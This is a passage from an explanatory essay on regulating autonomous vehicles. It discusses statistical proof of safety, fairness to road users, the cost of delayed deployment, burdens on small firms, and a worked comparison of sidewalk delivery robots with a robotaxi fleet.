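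Koopman and Widen add that a car might owe its whole 10% advantage to automatic emergency braking, while its computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Society could then save more lives by installing automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. They cite an estimate that early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, after adjustment. The feature still needed a human supervisor, so the figure doesn't apply to robotaxis, but it shows that a computer making driving less safe is a real possibility.

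### Consent, uneven risk and trust

Reducing total deaths may still be unfair to some of the people who bear the risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that developers should consider how vulnerable people are, and whether they face the risk voluntarily and with consent. Unlike passengers, who choose to ride in a robotaxi, road workers have not agreed to be near one. People on the road today also bear some of the risk for the benefit of people who will travel decades from now, much as early users do under bootstrapping.

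*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) says the harm caused by delay is perhaps the strongest argument against spending time on the ethics of these cars. It replies that making one group safer may put another at greater risk. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which people might reject even though it would save 900 lives overall. They also cite a European Commission report on ethics, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before. This rule is demanding because risk takes longer to measure for smaller groups. But regulators can act on a visible pattern of dangerous behavior before they have a reliable rate of harm, as California did for construction workers.

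Courts also judge individual acts. Koopman and Widen write that somebody who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". Similarly, halving road deaths would not excuse a fleet for running a red light. Koopman's blog post *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that stories about individual robotaxis easily overwhelm abstract statistics.

Kalra accepts that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and possibly cause the greatest loss of life of all. She said the right moment for release is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. If each year of delay leads to about the same number of deaths, then a one-year delay leads to as many expected deaths as a 10% chance of a ten-year setback. A year spent on a serious safety case would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such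 a setback by more than ten percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, but the RAND argument is much stronger against demanding near-perfection than against taking a few extra months to look for defeaters.

### Do these requirements favor large firms?

A massive testing requirement would favor large firms the most. Five cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 270 years to cover 300 million miles, which Waymo's fleet could do in under four months. An established operator also earns fares while it collects miles, but a newcomer has to pay for its test driving without that income. If mileage were the main condition for entry, the companies already in the market might face little competition.

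The cost of a safety case depends more on the design than on the number of vehicles, so large firms pay less per vehicle. A $1 million case comes to about $220 per car for a fleet of 4,488, but $50,000 per robot for a fleet of 20 delivery robots. The short, proportionate cases that Haddon-Cave demands would help small firms, as would the template cases that Rushby favors.

How licensing affects small firms depends on how the authority runs it. Fixed fees and long waits are hardest on a firm with little money, and a large firm can afford lobbyists. But a license can help a small firm by giving customers a reason to trust a company they have never heard of. Under Smith's procedure, newcomers could learn from the hazards listed in established firms' published safety cases, though they would have to reveal their own best ideas to rivals with more engineers.

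It makes sense to base the regulatory burden on how severely a machine can hurt someone and how much it will operate. Lighter rules for every small firm would be a poor solution, because a pedestrian hit by a start-up's car is hurt just as badly as one hit by Waymo's.

### A delivery robot and a robotaxi

Suppose a small firm wants to run 20 delivery robots on a town's sidewalks, and a large operator wants to run 5,000 robotaxis. The numbers below are invented, except for the robotaxi target, which is ten times better than the rate for human drivers.

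| | Delivery robots | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and top speed | 35 kg at 4 mph | 2,000 kg at 30 mph |
| Miles per vehicle per year | 6,000 | 50,000 |
| Miles per fleet per year | 120,000 | 250 million |
| Event to limit | A bump without lasting injury | A fatal crash |
| Highest tolerable rate | 1 per 20,000 miles | 1 per billion miles |
| Clean miles for 95% confidence | 60,000 | 3 billion |
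| Time for the whole fleet | 6 months | 12 years |

The town can use a trial to answer the question about bumps from the robots. It could let the firm start on a few quiet streets with a person walking behind each robot, then remove the escorts if the trial goes well. The robotaxi test would take 12 years, which is longer than the operator can wait, and would expose the public to the whole fleet throughout.

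A robot could cause worse accidents than bumps. It could trip an elderly person, trap a wheelchair user at a curb, or roll into traffic and make a driver swerve. Sixty thousand miles would be too few to show that such accidents are rare enough, so the firm also needs a safety case. This can be short because the robots carry so little energy. At full speed, each car in the example carries more than 3,000 times as much. If the motor physically cannot exceed 4 miles per hour, no software update can make the robot go faster. The firm would still have to explain what happens at curbs and crossings, perhaps by having a person take control there. London and Danks note that developers can more easily discover the full range of situations in a tightly controlled setting, which is a good reason to start on a few familiar streets.

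The robotaxi operator needs a much fuller assurance case, reviewed by critics it did not choose, and a staged license from an authority that receives crash data automatically. It should also face unannounced tests. These measures would be expensive in total but would cost little per car. If the fleet had fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, it would have two or three a year, so even a modest improvement would be worth a great deal.

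Suppose the robot firm grows from 20 robots to 2,000, and its safety case justifies 90% confidence that the robots have no fault that could seriously injure anyone. By Rushby's rule of thumb, a clean trial of 60,000 miles then supports about 600,000 more miles. That is five years of operation for 20 robots but only 18 days for 2,000. The bump rate considered tolerable for 20 robots would also produce 600 bumps a year instead of six, which the town might not accept. Although each robot is as safe as before, the larger fleet needs continuous monitoring and a limit on how fast it may grow.

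If the firm instead keeps 20 robots but raises their speed to 15 miles per hour for use in bicycle lanes, each one carries 14 times as much kinetic energy. The argument from low speed no longer holds, so the firm needs a new assurance case before it deploys any of the faster robots.

A start-up with only ten robotaxis is the hardest case for testing. Together, the cars would drive 500,000 miles a year, so even if they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have about a 95% chance of finishing the year without a fatal crash. The small fleet limits how many people the cars could kill, but a clean record would be almost no evidence of how dangerous they are to a pedestrian who steps in front of one. The start-up therefore needs a thorough safety case before its first driverless trip, even though it has fewer vehicles than the delivery firm.
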